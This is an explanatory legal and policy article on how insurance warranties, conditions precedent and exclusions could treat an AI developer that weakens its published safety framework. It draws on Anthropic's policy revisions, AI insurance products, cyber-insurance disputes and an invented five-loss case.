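# Breach of insurance warranties and conditions when an AI developer weakens its safety practices

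## What are insurance warranties and conditions, and how could they cover AI safety?

An insurance warranty is a promise that the buyer of a policy makes to the insurer, and the insurer's duty to pay depends on it. For example, a shipowner might promise to sail with a crew of twenty, or a warehouse owner might promise to keep the sprinklers working. A company that builds advanced AI could promise to test each new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Several developers already publish similar commitments outside any insurance contract, and they revise them often, though not always to make them stricter. If a developer's insurance depends on such a commitment and the developer then weakens it, someone has to decide which of the policy year's losses the insurer must still pay for. The rules for deciding this are mostly old, were not written with AI in mind, and differ between the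 United Kingdom and the US states.

### How a liability policy works

An AI developer that buys liability insurance (the insured) pays the insurer a premium. In return, the insurer agrees to pay what the developer legally owes to others, up to a maximum sum (the limit), for harm that happens during the policy period, usually a year. Some liability policies instead cover claims brought during that period, whenever the harm happened.

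An insurer's refusal to pay can also hurt third parties who never signed the contract, such as a client whose data an AI system deleted or a hospital whose network went down. If the insurer has a good ground for refusing, the developer still owes the injured party the money and has to find it elsewhere. A rich developer may manage that, but if the developer is insolvent, the injured party bears the loss even though it broke no promise.

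Insurers want safety terms because the business changes after they set the price. They base the price on how they understand the business at the start of the policy, then carry the risk for the following twelve months.

### One promise in several legal forms

Before buying a policy, the developer answers the insurer's questions. These answers are representations, which are statements that help the insurer decide whether to sell the policy and at what price. In the UK, the consequences of a false answer depend on whether the developer gave it deliberately or recklessly, and on what the insurer would have done had it known the truth. But a representation describes how things are when the developer makes it, and does not commit the developer to keeping them that way.

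A warranty is a stricter kind of term. In a shop, the seller gives the buyer a warranty, but in insurance the buyer gives one to the insurer. Section 33 of the Marine Insurance Act 1906 defines the term for marine insurance, and the courts developed the law on other kinds of insurance in parallel. The insured may make a promise about future conduct, that "some particular thing shall or shall not be done", or affirm that a particular state of facts exists. It must comply exactly, even on a point that makes no difference to the risk. According to the government's explanatory notes to the *Insurance Act 2015* (2015), the Act kept this definition and changed only the consequences of a breach. Marsh's *The Insurance Act 2015* (2016), a broker's guide for policyholders, gives the example of a ship that must carry a crew of twenty but sails with eighteen, which puts the owner in breach until two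 more sailors come aboard.

A condition precedent is a term that the insured must meet before the insurer is liable, either under the whole policy or for a particular claim. In Marsh's examples, an insurer may refuse to start cover until it has a survey of the property, or it may require the insured to report each claim within a fixed time. An insured that reports late usually loses that claim but stays covered for later ones. Policies also contain bare conditions, which are weaker. If the insured breaches one, the insurer can only recover damages, and it must show that the breach harmed it.

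The remaining two forms need no promise from the insured. An exclusion removes a described kind of loss from the cover. A term defining the risk as a whole sets out what the policy insures in the first place. The explanatory notes to the *Insurance Act 2015* give the example of a requirement that a property or vehicle is not for commercial use. This category matters in the UK because section 11 of the Act does not apply to such terms. For other terms, section 11 sometimes stops an insurer from relying on a breach that could not have made the actual loss more likely. The line between the two forms is not sharp, and Marsh pointed out in 2016 that an insurer could argue that an exclusion also defines the risk, since it limits the scope of the cover.

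The table gives an invented policy wording for each form, using one safety practice as the example: testing by outside experts before release.

| Form | Possible wording | Effect if the developer releases an untested model in mid-year |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | On the application form: "Outside experts tested every model we now offer." | None, if the statement was true when the developer made it |
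| Warranty of present fact | "The insured warrants that, when this policy begins, outside experts have tested every model on offer." | None, if it was true on the first day |
| Warranty of future conduct | "The insured warrants that it will release no model before outside experts have tested it." | Breach on the day of release, whether or not any harm follows |
| Condition precedent to a claim | "The insurer is liable for a claim only if the insured obtained outside test results for the model concerned before releasing it." | Claims about that model fail the condition; claims about other models do not |
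| Exclusion | "This policy does not cover harm caused by a model that outside experts had not tested before release." | No breach, but harm from that model falls outside the cover |
| Term defining the risk as a whole | "This policy insures the business of supplying models that outside experts tested before release." | No breach, but supplying that model was never part of the insured business |

The terms in the bottom three rows remove nearly the same losses from cover, but they work differently in law, and that difference can decide who pays. Marsh warned policyholders to watch for insurers who try to avoid parts of the 2015 Act by turning warranties into conditions precedent or by writing exclusions.

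A single clause can also contain more than one kind of term. Norton Rose Fulbright, a law firm, describes a 2025 Court of Appeal case, *Lonham v Scotbeef*, about a cold-storage company whose customer's meat had gone mouldy. As a condition precedent to the insurer's liability, the company's policy required it to declare its current trading terms at the start, keep trading on those terms during the policy, and take reasonable steps to put them into all its contracts. The court held that the declaration was a representation and the other two requirements were warranties. Because the company had broken a warranty, the insurer owed nothing. If the whole clause had been a representation, the insurer would have had to pay because the company's error was innocent, though most likely after an adjustment for the premium it would have charged.

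An AI developer could promise its insurer more than it intends. The statement "We have outside experts test our models" could be read as describing what the developer does now or as committing it to keep up that testing for the year.

### What a safety framework is

An insurer is unlikely to list each test in the policy when it can refer to the developer's existing safety framework. This is a published document in which the developer states which dangers it tests its models for and which safeguards it will apply before going further. Usually, the developer sets a capability threshold, tests for it, and applies stronger safeguards if a model reaches it. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

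*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve companies with a safety framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. All twelve frameworks included safeguards for models in use. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in 2023, but California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one.

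All twelve frameworks also provide for their own revision, which may be their most important feature for an insurer. A promise to follow "the framework" could mean the version in force when the policy began or the version in force on the day of the loss. Only the first reading holds the developer to the version the insurer used to set the premium.

### Three ways to weaken a practice

A developer can rewrite its safety framework to require less, fail to follow the framework as written, or grant an exception that lets one model or customer go without a safeguard that still applies to the rest. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a running history of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and its documents contain examples of each.

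The largest rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that pledge with a list of measures the company plans to take whatever its rivals do and a list of recommendations for the whole industry. The company wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

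Anthropic kept some commitments to delay, with conditions attached. It will delay if it has, or is about to have, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if necessary to match its competitors' protections, where there is strong evidence that every developer with such a model can make a strong case for safety. The new version also introduced a published roadmap of safety goals, which the company described as "not hard commitments".

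Anthropic argues in the policy itself that it faces a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on all developers together, so if one stops while the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, and that it could not always tell whether a model had crossed one. It also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to build the safeguards for the most capable models alone. On that last point, it cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of security for model weights (the files that make up a trained model) "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*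 quotes an executive who put the collective action argument more bluntly, seeing no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic also described an option it turned down, which was to keep the structure of the old policy but define the higher safeguards so loosely that compliance would be easy. It judged that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. An insurer should worry about this at least as much as about an open rewrite, since the promise would look the same from outside.

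Anthropic's own policy allowed it to do this. Holden Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, noted that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. An insurance promise tied to the old version would not have allowed such changes unless the parties had written that into the contract.

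Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July, kept the February position. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive still opposes stopping or pausing development, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Within one year, Anthropic had loosened its written policy and then acted more cautiously than the February text required. Because a developer's written policy and its conduct can move in opposite directions, an insurance term has to specify which one it applies to.

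Rewrites can also be small. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

The best evidence of a developer failing to follow an unchanged safety policy comes from Anthropic's review of its first year under its own policy. The company reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do (Anthropic, 2026). It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which seems plausible for the three-day delay. But a warranty requires exact compliance, and a test finished three days late does not meet that standard. Anthropic responded to the missed deadline partly by extending the interval to six months in the next version of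 the policy, explaining that rushing tests makes them worse.

Exceptions are harder to classify because a framework may allow some of them. In version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic allows exemptions for trusted users from its classifier guards, the filters that block dangerous requests, and commits to reporting noteworthy departures from the safeguards it describes, including temporary ones. A developer that grants a kind of exemption its framework allows is still following the framework, but a developer whose executive waives a required test is not, even if the executive has a good reason and documents it carefully.

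### An invented case

The following case is invented. It puts a rewrite, a missed test and a later repair into a single year.

An AI developer pays a $10m premium for a liability policy with a $200m limit, covering harm that happens in 2027. The developer promises in the policy to "maintain and comply with" version 3 of its safety framework. Under version 3, outside experts must test every model for biological and cyber dangers before release, and the developer must monitor its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own).

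In January the developer releases Model K after the full set of tests. On 1 April it adopts version 4 of the framework, which drops the outside tests. On 15 June it releases Model M without them. On 1 September it restores version 3 and has outside experts test M. The promise has two verbs, and the developer stops satisfying them on different dates. It stops maintaining version 3 on 1 April, but before 15 June it releases nothing that version 3 would have held back.

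Five losses occur during the year.

| Loss | Date | What happens | Amount | Framework in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 March | Model K deletes a client's data | $20m | Version 3 |
| B | 1 May | Model K does the same to another client | $10m | Version 4 |
| C | 20 July | A copyright claim arises over Model M's outputs | $15m | Version 4 |
| D | 10 August | A user attacks a hospital network with Model M | $80m | Version 4 |
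| E | 1 November | A second attack takes place, through access gained in August | $50m | Version 3, restored |

We assume that the developer is legally liable for each of these sums, and that the insurer would have paid all five if the developer had kept to version 3 throughout. The five sums total $175m, which is below the limit, so if the insurer pays less than that, the reason is the safety promise and the law that governs it.

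## Does any insurance now depend on a firm's safety practices?

Some insurance does depend on a firm's safety practices, but mainly insurance for companies that sell AI products to other businesses. Frontier developers are the few companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that build the most capable models. No policy made public by December 2026 ties a frontier developer's cover to its own safety framework, so the promise in the invented case has no known counterpart. The closest parallel is in cyber insurance, where insurers have made cover depend on security practices for more than a decade and have sometimes refused to pay when a customer did not keep them up.

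### Cover that starts with a test

The clearest link between safety tests and AI cover comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025. It publishes a standard called AIUC-1, which has more than fifty controls in areas such as safety, security and reliability, and an outside auditor checks a company's AI product against it. In an interview with Fortune (2025), Rune Kvist, who runs AIUC, compared this to car insurance, where drivers pay less if their car has airbags. An AI system that passes the audit could similarly get better terms. He saw a need for this partly because AI companies were already retreating from their voluntary safety commitments.

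At least one customer, ElevenLabs, became eligible for a policy on its AI voice agents through AIUC-1 certification, according to *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment*. Certification involved more than 5,000 simulated attempts to make the agents fail.

AIUC also keeps checking companies after they buy cover. According to a profile in the newsletter Why You Should Join, companies renew their certificate every year, undergo technical retests at least every quarter, and pay a premium based on the audit. In the invented case, a quarterly retest at the end of June would have come two weeks after the release of Model M but six weeks before the attack on the hospital network. A company that fails a retest could presumably lose its certificate. Whether it would also lose its cover mid-year depends on the wording of its policy, which is not clear from the public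 descriptions of the product.

AIUC-1 also differs from a safety framework in that the customer did not write it and cannot amend it. A company that wants to drop a test must either fail the audit or persuade AIUC to change the standard for everyone.

Armilla, a Toronto company that sells AI insurance through the Lloyd's market in London, also assesses a system before insuring it. Its product, launched in 2025, pays out if the system later performs much worse than it did in the assessment. This is nearly the reverse of a safety warranty, because the policy covers a decline in performance. The assessment does not commit the customer to keeping particular safeguards in place.

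### A doubtful report about QBE

The insurer QBE sells an endorsement (an addition to a standard policy) that covers fines under AI laws. According to *The coverage gap*, an article in the newsletter AI Central, customers must show that they comply with the governance framework of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. If so, the endorsement would be a rare case of cover that depends on a public body's safety rules.

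QBE's own descriptions do not support this. QBE (2025) announced cover for "fines, penalties and defense costs for evolving regulations" and mentioned no compliance requirement. QBE's *Insuring the Emerging AI Regulatory Landscape* describes the endorsement in similar terms. Neither document is the contract, and QBE notes in the announcement that the actual policy language governs, so the policy could still contain a requirement. But AI Central quotes no policy wording and names no source for the requirement.

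It would also be odd for QBE to require full compliance. Regulators fine companies for breaking the Act, so a policy that covered only fully compliant companies would pay for little beyond the cost of defending mistaken accusations. A narrower requirement, such as having certain procedures in place at purchase, would make more sense, since a company with good procedures can still break a rule. No public information shows whether QBE checks compliance or procedures, either at purchase or during the policy.

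QBE offers its customers a self-assessment of how they govern AI, which its brochure *AI Governance Review* describes as a benefit of being a customer. The customer answers questions and downloads an improvement plan. Nothing in the brochure makes cover depend on the answers.

Insurers also have simpler ways to limit what they might pay. Life Insurance International, summarising a Financial Times story, reported that a QBE cyber policy worth up to $5m would pay only about $250,000 for "LLMjacking", in which criminals use a company's AI systems at the company's expense. QBE replied that it was "not retreating" from AI risks and that its changes added protection. Either way, a cap like this protects the insurer and does not depend on the customer's conduct.

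Broader exclusions can remove cover however careful a company is, so they give it no reason to test its models. AI Central reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked US state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard corporate liability policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Verisk, which writes standard policy language for much of the US market, published forms in January 2026 that let insurers exclude generative AI. A sample exclusion in the Lloyd's Market Association's *AI and Policy Wordings* (2026) applies to the "use, deployment, development, or integration" of AI in a company's business.

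Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, treats insurers' withdrawal from AI as a problem for policymakers and proposes four measures to build a stronger market. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests that insurers could ask for evidence of AI governance, just as cyber insurers set minimum requirements. Only a few specialist firms seem to ask for such evidence so far.

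### What frontier developers can buy

Being unable to buy enough insurance is a more basic problem for frontier developers than strict safety terms. Anthropic acknowledged the risk in its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before listing its shares. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the company warned that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident. The article gives no figure for Anthropic's cover and mentions no safety condition in Anthropic's policies.

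*Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5bn copyright settlement. Semafor had reported in October 2025 that some of the money would come from the company's own funds. This shortfall gives weight to the prospectus's warning, which would prove little alone because companies list every risk they can think of. Sellers also notes that the filing discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without a maximum.

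OpenAI's position looked similar. Press reports in October 2025 put its cover for AI risks at up to $300m. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* cites another person who thought the true figure was much lower, but everyone the reporters spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims the company faced. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, said in the same article that the industry did not yet have enough capacity to cover companies that provide AI models.

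According to AI Central, Kalinich said that insurers could absorb a $400m or $500m loss from one company. He feared a fault in a widely used model that would set off thousands of claims at once. The $200m limit in the invented case is therefore a plausible size for a policy, but it would cover little of the losses in a disaster of that kind.

A company that cannot buy enough cover can insure itself through a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, writes that Google and Microsoft already use captives and expects major AI companies to do the same if insurers exclude catastrophic AI risks. He objects that a captive is not independent enough to check its parent's behaviour. A safety promise to a captive would be weak because the parent could tell the captive to overlook a breach, and even if the captive refused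 a claim over a dropped safeguard, the money would stay in the same corporate group.

Large developers also have less need of an insurer's approval than small ones. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, describes smaller AI vendors that need insurance to win contracts with big customers and must adopt certain safeguards to get it. According to the paper, this practice began after Microsoft promised in 2023 to protect customers from copyright claims over its AI tools and other companies made similar promises. Smaller vendors had to buy insurance to make their promises credible, while Microsoft could rely on its own wealth.

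The shortage of cover could help insurers insist on strict terms, because a developer that wants $200m of outside cover may have few other insurers to choose from. But the developer might decide that $200m is too little to justify giving an outsider a say over its releases. No such negotiation has become public, so it is hard to know whether a developer would accept those terms.

### An insurer owned by the developers

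In September 2026, Trout, Kvist and Dattani proposed in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that frontier developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. The mutual would enforce standards on its members, have them review one another's incidents, and pool money for safety research. Trout and colleagues argue that lawsuits will not achieve the same results because courts are slow and poorly equipped for the subject, and most cases end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, without any expert inquiry into what went wrong.

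Trout had set out much of the reasoning in January. Each member of the mutual would pay a premium based on how risky its practices were and how active it was. The mutual would be more independent than a captive because no single member would control the board. He also argued that members would have good reason to watch each other, because a serious accident at one company could turn the public and regulators against the whole industry, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power.

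Nuclear power is also Trout's main evidence that the approach can work. A mutual covers some of the risks of US nuclear plants, and a joint-underwriting company, a dedicated pool for risks that ordinary insurers avoid, covers others. The insurers inspect plants and rate their safety. Trout reports that serious safety incidents have fallen more than tenfold and credits insurers with a good part of the decline. He adds that the insurers' estimate of about one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation proved roughly right, while a government report of the time estimated one per 20,000.

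The insurers' pricing record is impressive given how little data they had. Their safety record is harder to interpret because nuclear plants also have a government regulator, whose effect is hard to separate from the insurers'. The proposers also have a commercial interest. Kvist and Dattani founded AIUC and Trout works there, so they would probably gain if AI companies needed standards and audits. Trout notes that he finished the research behind his January article before he joined, and that AIUC did not fund it.

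A mutual might help with the collective action problem that Anthropic cited when it gave up its pause pledge, because a standard that bound every member would not leave the careful ones at a disadvantage. But the members would own the body that set the standard, so if they all wanted to drop an expensive test, its board could vote to drop it even if no single company controlled the board. A developer outside the mutual would also not have to follow the standard.

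Expelling a member that weakened its practices could also raise legal questions. Trout says US law shields insurers from much of federal antitrust law but not from rules against boycotts, so the mutual could not exclude an AI company arbitrarily. It would need to show that it had a real reason, and probably that it treated other members the same way. If developers will not form a mutual, Trout suggests the government could require them to carry catastrophe cover and push insurers into a joint-underwriting company to provide it. He expects this to bring higher premiums and more hostile relations.

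### Two cyber claims, and a policy undone

Cyber insurers have already dealt with customers who did not maintain the protections they had described. The best-known case is Cottage Health, a hospital group in southern California. Its insurer, Columbia Casualty, alleged in a federal court complaint in May 2015 that the records of about 32,500 patients had sat on a server open to the internet for several weeks in late 2013. Patients sued, and Columbia paid $4.125m to settle their claims while reserving its right to dispute the cover. It then sued Cottage to get the money back.

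Columbia relied on an exclusion for "failure to follow minimum required practices". The exclusion removed coverage for any loss "based upon, directly or indirectly arising out of, or in any way involving" a failure to "continuously implement the procedures and risk controls identified in the Insured's application". Cottage had stated in its application, for example, that it checked for security patches every week and installed them within thirty days. Columbia alleged that Cottage had not kept this up and had left factory settings unchanged.

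The word "continuously" turned each answer on the application form from a representation into a standard that Cottage had to meet throughout the policy period to be sure of payment.

The exclusion required only a loose link between the lapse and the loss. It applied to any loss that "involved" the failure, so Columbia did not have to show that better patching would have kept the records private. Columbia also cited a separate term that required no such link. In it, Cottage warranted, as a condition precedent to cover, that it would maintain the same controls.

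The court never decided whether Columbia could rely on either term. In July 2015 the judge dismissed the case because the policy required the parties to try mediation first, and Columbia had not done so. Columbia remained free to sue again, and the parties returned to court in 2016, but there appears to be no published ruling on what the exclusion meant. Lawyers often mention the case as a warning to policyholders, but it shows only how an insurer might argue, not whether the argument would succeed.

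In Ontario, the City of Hamilton's insurer turned down its claim for a cyberattack. On 25 February 2024, attackers used ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, to disable about 80% of the city's network. They demanded about C$18.5m, and the city refused. By July 2025, when the city disclosed the insurer's decision, it had spent about C$18.3m on response and recovery.

Some city departments had not yet introduced multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code on their phone. The city said its policy excluded losses where the absence of this protection was the root cause of the breach. This required a stricter causal link than Cottage Health's policy did. If the attackers would have got in anyway through an unrelated flaw, the exclusion should not have applied. The insurer took the view that the missing protection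 was the root cause, and the city had to bear the cost. No court appears to have tested that view.

A third dispute also concerned multi-factor authentication, but it involved a different kind of term. In July 2022 the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack that May. Travelers alleged that the company had greatly overstated its use of multi-factor authentication on its insurance application. Within weeks the two sides agreed to treat the policy as void from the start. Travelers based its case on misrepresentation, so it did not need to link the missing protection to the attack.

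These terms would have very different effects in the invented case. The table shows those effects if an insurer adapted each term to outside testing of AI models, the developer described its tests truthfully when it applied for cover, and a court enforced the words as written, leaving aside any statute that limits their effect.

| Term | Link required between lapse and loss | Loss B: Model K, tested, deletes data | Loss D: attack using Model M, untested |
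|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia's exclusion | Loose: the loss must in some way involve the lapse | Insurer pays | Insurer probably refuses |
| Columbia's condition precedent | None | Insurer refuses, if dropping the rule on 1 April already broke the term | Insurer refuses |
| Hamilton's exclusion | Strict: the lapse must be the root cause | Insurer pays | Insurer refuses only if the missing test was the root cause |
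| Representation, as in the Travelers case | None | Insurer pays, because the answers were true | Insurer pays, because the answers were true |

On the $80m hospital claim, then, the insurer might owe everything or nothing depending on a few words in the policy.

### How often insurers enforce these terms

There seems to be no public count of how often cyber insurers refuse claims because of a security lapse. Lawsuits and press reports are a poor guide because an insurer that discovers a lapse may use it to negotiate a smaller payment, which neither side has much reason to disclose. The three disputes show that insurers sometimes rely on such terms, but not how often.

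The evidence on whether competition leads insurers to drop safety terms is also indirect. After Columbia sued Cottage, lawyers who represent policyholders advised companies to get similar exclusions removed before signing. An insurer that wants the business has a reason to agree, particularly when prices are falling, as they have been in cyber insurance since about 2023. An AI insurer could face the same pressure if a rival offered the same coverage limit without the safety term.

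Despite competition, cyber insurers still set some security requirements. Trout reports that they have come to require certain protections in common, including multi-factor authentication and software that watches individual computers for signs of attack. Many insurers that used to rely on a long annual questionnaire now scan customers' systems continuously, partly through arrangements with the big cloud companies. An insurer that finds a weakness this way can tell the customer to fix it before an attack, instead of waiting for a claim and then arguing about who promised what.

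An AI developer would be harder to watch in this way. An insurer could attack a released model to see how it behaves, which Trout describes as fairly cheap. But the insurer could not tell from outside whether experts had tested the model before release, or whether the developer had quietly shortened the tests. EconoFact notes that even ordinary cyber assessments can require deep technical expertise and intrusive access to a company's internal systems. A frontier developer would have to show the insurer some of its most closely guarded work.

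Insurers may also have reasons not to investigate an incident too closely. Trout describes cases in which lawyers provided by a cyber insurer stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence that victims could use. If a policy also excluded losses from a lapse in security, the policyholder would have its own reason to avoid recording the facts needed to apply that exclusion.

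## When does changing a safety framework count as a breach?

The hypothetical developer replaced version 3 of its safety framework on 1 April and released Model M without outside tests on 15 June. Its insurance policy required it to "maintain and comply with" version 3. Small changes to that wording could determine whether the same conduct put the developer in breach from April, from June or not at all.

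### Four possible promises

If the developer had promised only to comply with version 3, adopting version 4 would not break that promise, because version 3 sets requirements to be met before a release and the developer released nothing new in April. The breach would occur on 15 June. It would occur earlier only if version 3 had rules for amending it, such as a board vote, and the developer ignored them.

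A promise to comply with the framework "as amended from time to time" protects the insurer much less. Version 4 did not require outside tests, so the developer did not breach this promise by releasing Model M. A developer would still breach it by breaking its current rules, for example by switching off the monitoring of its agents while version 4 required it.

If the developer instead promised to maintain version 3 in force, it breaks that promise on 1 April by replacing the document, ten weeks before it releases an untested model. The developer could reply that "maintain" means keeping up the practices, which it did until June. Cover for Loss B, the $10m claim from 1 May, could depend on which reading a court prefers. If the policy requires the developer only to maintain "a safety framework", version 4 satisfies that requirement, so there is no breach.

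The fourth possibility is a promise to take reasonable steps to follow version 3. The rewrite alone is probably not a breach, because the developer could have kept commissioning outside tests after 1 April, when its own rules no longer required them. Releasing Model M without trying to arrange any tests would probably breach the promise. The developer would have a good defence if it had hired competent testers and they had overlooked one of the dangers on the list.

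| Promise | 1 April: the developer adopts version 4 | 15 June: the developer releases Model M without outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Comply with version 3 | No breach | Breach |
| Comply with the framework as amended from time to time | No breach | No breach |
| Maintain version 3 in force | Breach, unless "maintain" refers only to the practices | Breach |
| Take reasonable steps to follow version 3 | Probably no breach | Probably a breach |

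David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, says in Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* that a risk manager can more easily vouch for what policies a company has than for how well its staff follow them. That is sensible advice for statements made on the day of signing. But for the coming year, a developer that expects to rewrite its framework takes a bigger risk by promising to keep a policy than by promising that its staff will follow its policies.

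### *Lonham v Scotbeef*

The closest authority is the Court of Appeal's *Lonham Group Limited v Scotbeef Limited & Anor* (2025), the first appeal judgment on how the Insurance Act 2015 treats representations and warranties. D&S Storage ran a refrigerated warehouse where Scotbeef, a meat producer, kept stock. In October 2019 six pallets of meat came back mouldy. An inspection in April 2020 found about 102 tonnes in a similar state, unfit for people or animals to eat. Scotbeef sued D&S for £395,588.

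D&S thought its liability was capped. Its trade association's standard terms limit a warehouse's liability to £250 a tonne, which would have reduced the claim to around £25,000, according to Deacon, Hopkins and Hunt (2025), in *Court of Appeal delivers first decision on representations and warranties*. But D&S and Scotbeef had no written contract. D&S's invoices mentioned the association's terms until February 2019, but only one did so after that, and only vaguely. The High Court held that the terms had never become part of the contract. D&S went into liquidation, so Scotbeef pursued its insurer, Lonham. Lonham had charged D&S a year's premium of £1,975 after hearing that it traded on capped terms.

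The policy listed several duties as conditions precedent to Lonham's liability, and three of them mattered:

1. D&S had to make a full declaration of its current trading conditions when the policy began.
2. During the policy, D&S had to trade continuously "under the conditions declared and approved by Underwriters in writing".
3. D&S had to take all reasonable and practicable steps to put its conditions into every contract, for example by naming them on every invoice. If it took those steps and still failed, it kept its cover for the resulting claim.

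The High Court judge read the three duties together and treated them all as representations because the declaration was plainly one. D&S had honestly believed that the trade terms applied, so Lonham could refuse the claim only by proving that it would not have insured D&S on any terms. Lonham had not proved this, and she ordered it to pay.

The Court of Appeal reversed her decision. Lord Justice Fraser, with whom the other two judges agreed, saw no reason why terms under one heading should all have the same legal character, and looked at the period each one covered. The declaration described the state of affairs on the first day. The second duty governed D&S's business with old and new customers over the following year, and the third governed contracts D&S had yet to make, so both were warranties of future conduct. The policy also expressly made them conditions precedent.

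Section 9 of the 2015 Act stops an insurer from turning a representation into a warranty, but it did not help Scotbeef, because these two terms had been promises from the start. D&S was in breach when the meat spoiled, and an insurer owes nothing under section 10 for a loss that happens while a warranty is broken.

Scotbeef's barrister objected that, on this reading, a company with one undeclared contract would break the second promise one second into the policy. Lord Justice Fraser answered that this could happen only if the company's declaration had already been wrong. That is true, but an honest mistake in the declaration alone might have cost D&S very little, and D&S lost the whole claim because the mistake was also a breach of warranty. An AI developer could face the same problem. If Anthropic had given an insurer a warranty about the tests that it later found fell short in its first-year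 review, it would have been in breach from the first such test, even if it sincerely believed it was complying.

### How far the comparison goes

D&S's second promise would read almost like the invented developer's if "safety framework" replaced "conditions". In both cases the insured tells the insurer how it runs its business, and the insurer sets the premium on that basis. The Court of Appeal stressed that only D&S could control the terms on which it traded. If a large customer had refused the standard terms, D&S could still have taken the business, but without cover for it. A developer that skips a test to meet a launch date makes the same kind of choice. Buckingham and Proctor were Lonham's barristers, but the judgment supports their conclusion in *Court of Appeal landmark decision on the application of the Insurance Act* that insurers can use clauses like this one to control the risks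 they take on.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Lonham could calculate what the trade terms were worth to it, since 102 tonnes at £250 a tonne is about £25,600, but nobody can say as precisely how much an outside test for cyber dangers reduces an insurer's expected losses. A court could also read D&S's invoices to decide whether it had used the trade terms, whereas many duties in a safety framework depend on the developer's own judgement.

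D&S could not quietly change the standard terms because the trade association wrote them, whereas a developer writes its own framework. Lonham's clause guarded against changes by covering only conditions that Lonham had approved in writing. If a policy merely mentions "the insured's safety framework", without requiring the insurer's approval, a developer could argue that the insurer cannot rely on *Lonham*.

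### Exact compliance and the better test

The Court of Appeal cited *De Hahn v Hartley*, a 1786 case, to show how strict the rule of exact compliance can be. A shipowner had warranted that his ship would sail from Liverpool with 50 hands. It left with 46, took on six more at Anglesey, and had 52 aboard at the time of the loss. The insurer owed nothing, because its liability had ended when the ship left Liverpool. Under the 2015 Act, a breach only suspends cover, but the duty to comply exactly remains.

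The rule is hardest to defend when the insured does something better than it promised. Suppose version 3 requires outside experts to question each new model about biological weapons. The developer instead has its own staff run a study in which novices attempt laboratory tasks with and without the model's help. The developer may well learn more about the danger this way, but it is in breach because no outside expert tested the model.

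The developer might still get paid under section 11 if it can prove that swapping the tests could not have increased the risk of the loss that actually occurred. That would be hard to prove if nobody had run the old test. It would be safer to run both tests until the policy expires, or to get the insurer's written approval for the new one.

Exact compliance may even require a developer to change its tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and says the company will reassess its evaluations as methods improve. A developer that warranted compliance with that text and then, out of caution, ran the same tests for a year could be in breach for failing to update them.

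### When the wording is doubtful

Insurers often learn about a developer's safety practices from its application form, but its answers may not promise anything about the future. In *Hussain v Brown* (1995), an English Court of Appeal case, the owner of commercial premises had told his fire insurers that the building had an intruder alarm. This was true when he signed the form in June 1992. By August he had stopped paying the alarm company, which suspended its service, and by October at the latest he had stopped using the alarm. The building caught fire in November.

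The insurers argued that his answer was a continuing promise to keep the alarm working, but the court disagreed. Lord Justice Saville held that no special rule of insurance law turns answers on a form into promises about the future. A court has to read the words in their context, and this question was about the present. In *Hales v Reliance*, an earlier judge had held that a shopkeeper's answer about inflammable goods bound him for the whole policy period, but Lord Justice Saville noted that nobody had shown that judge two contrary decisions.

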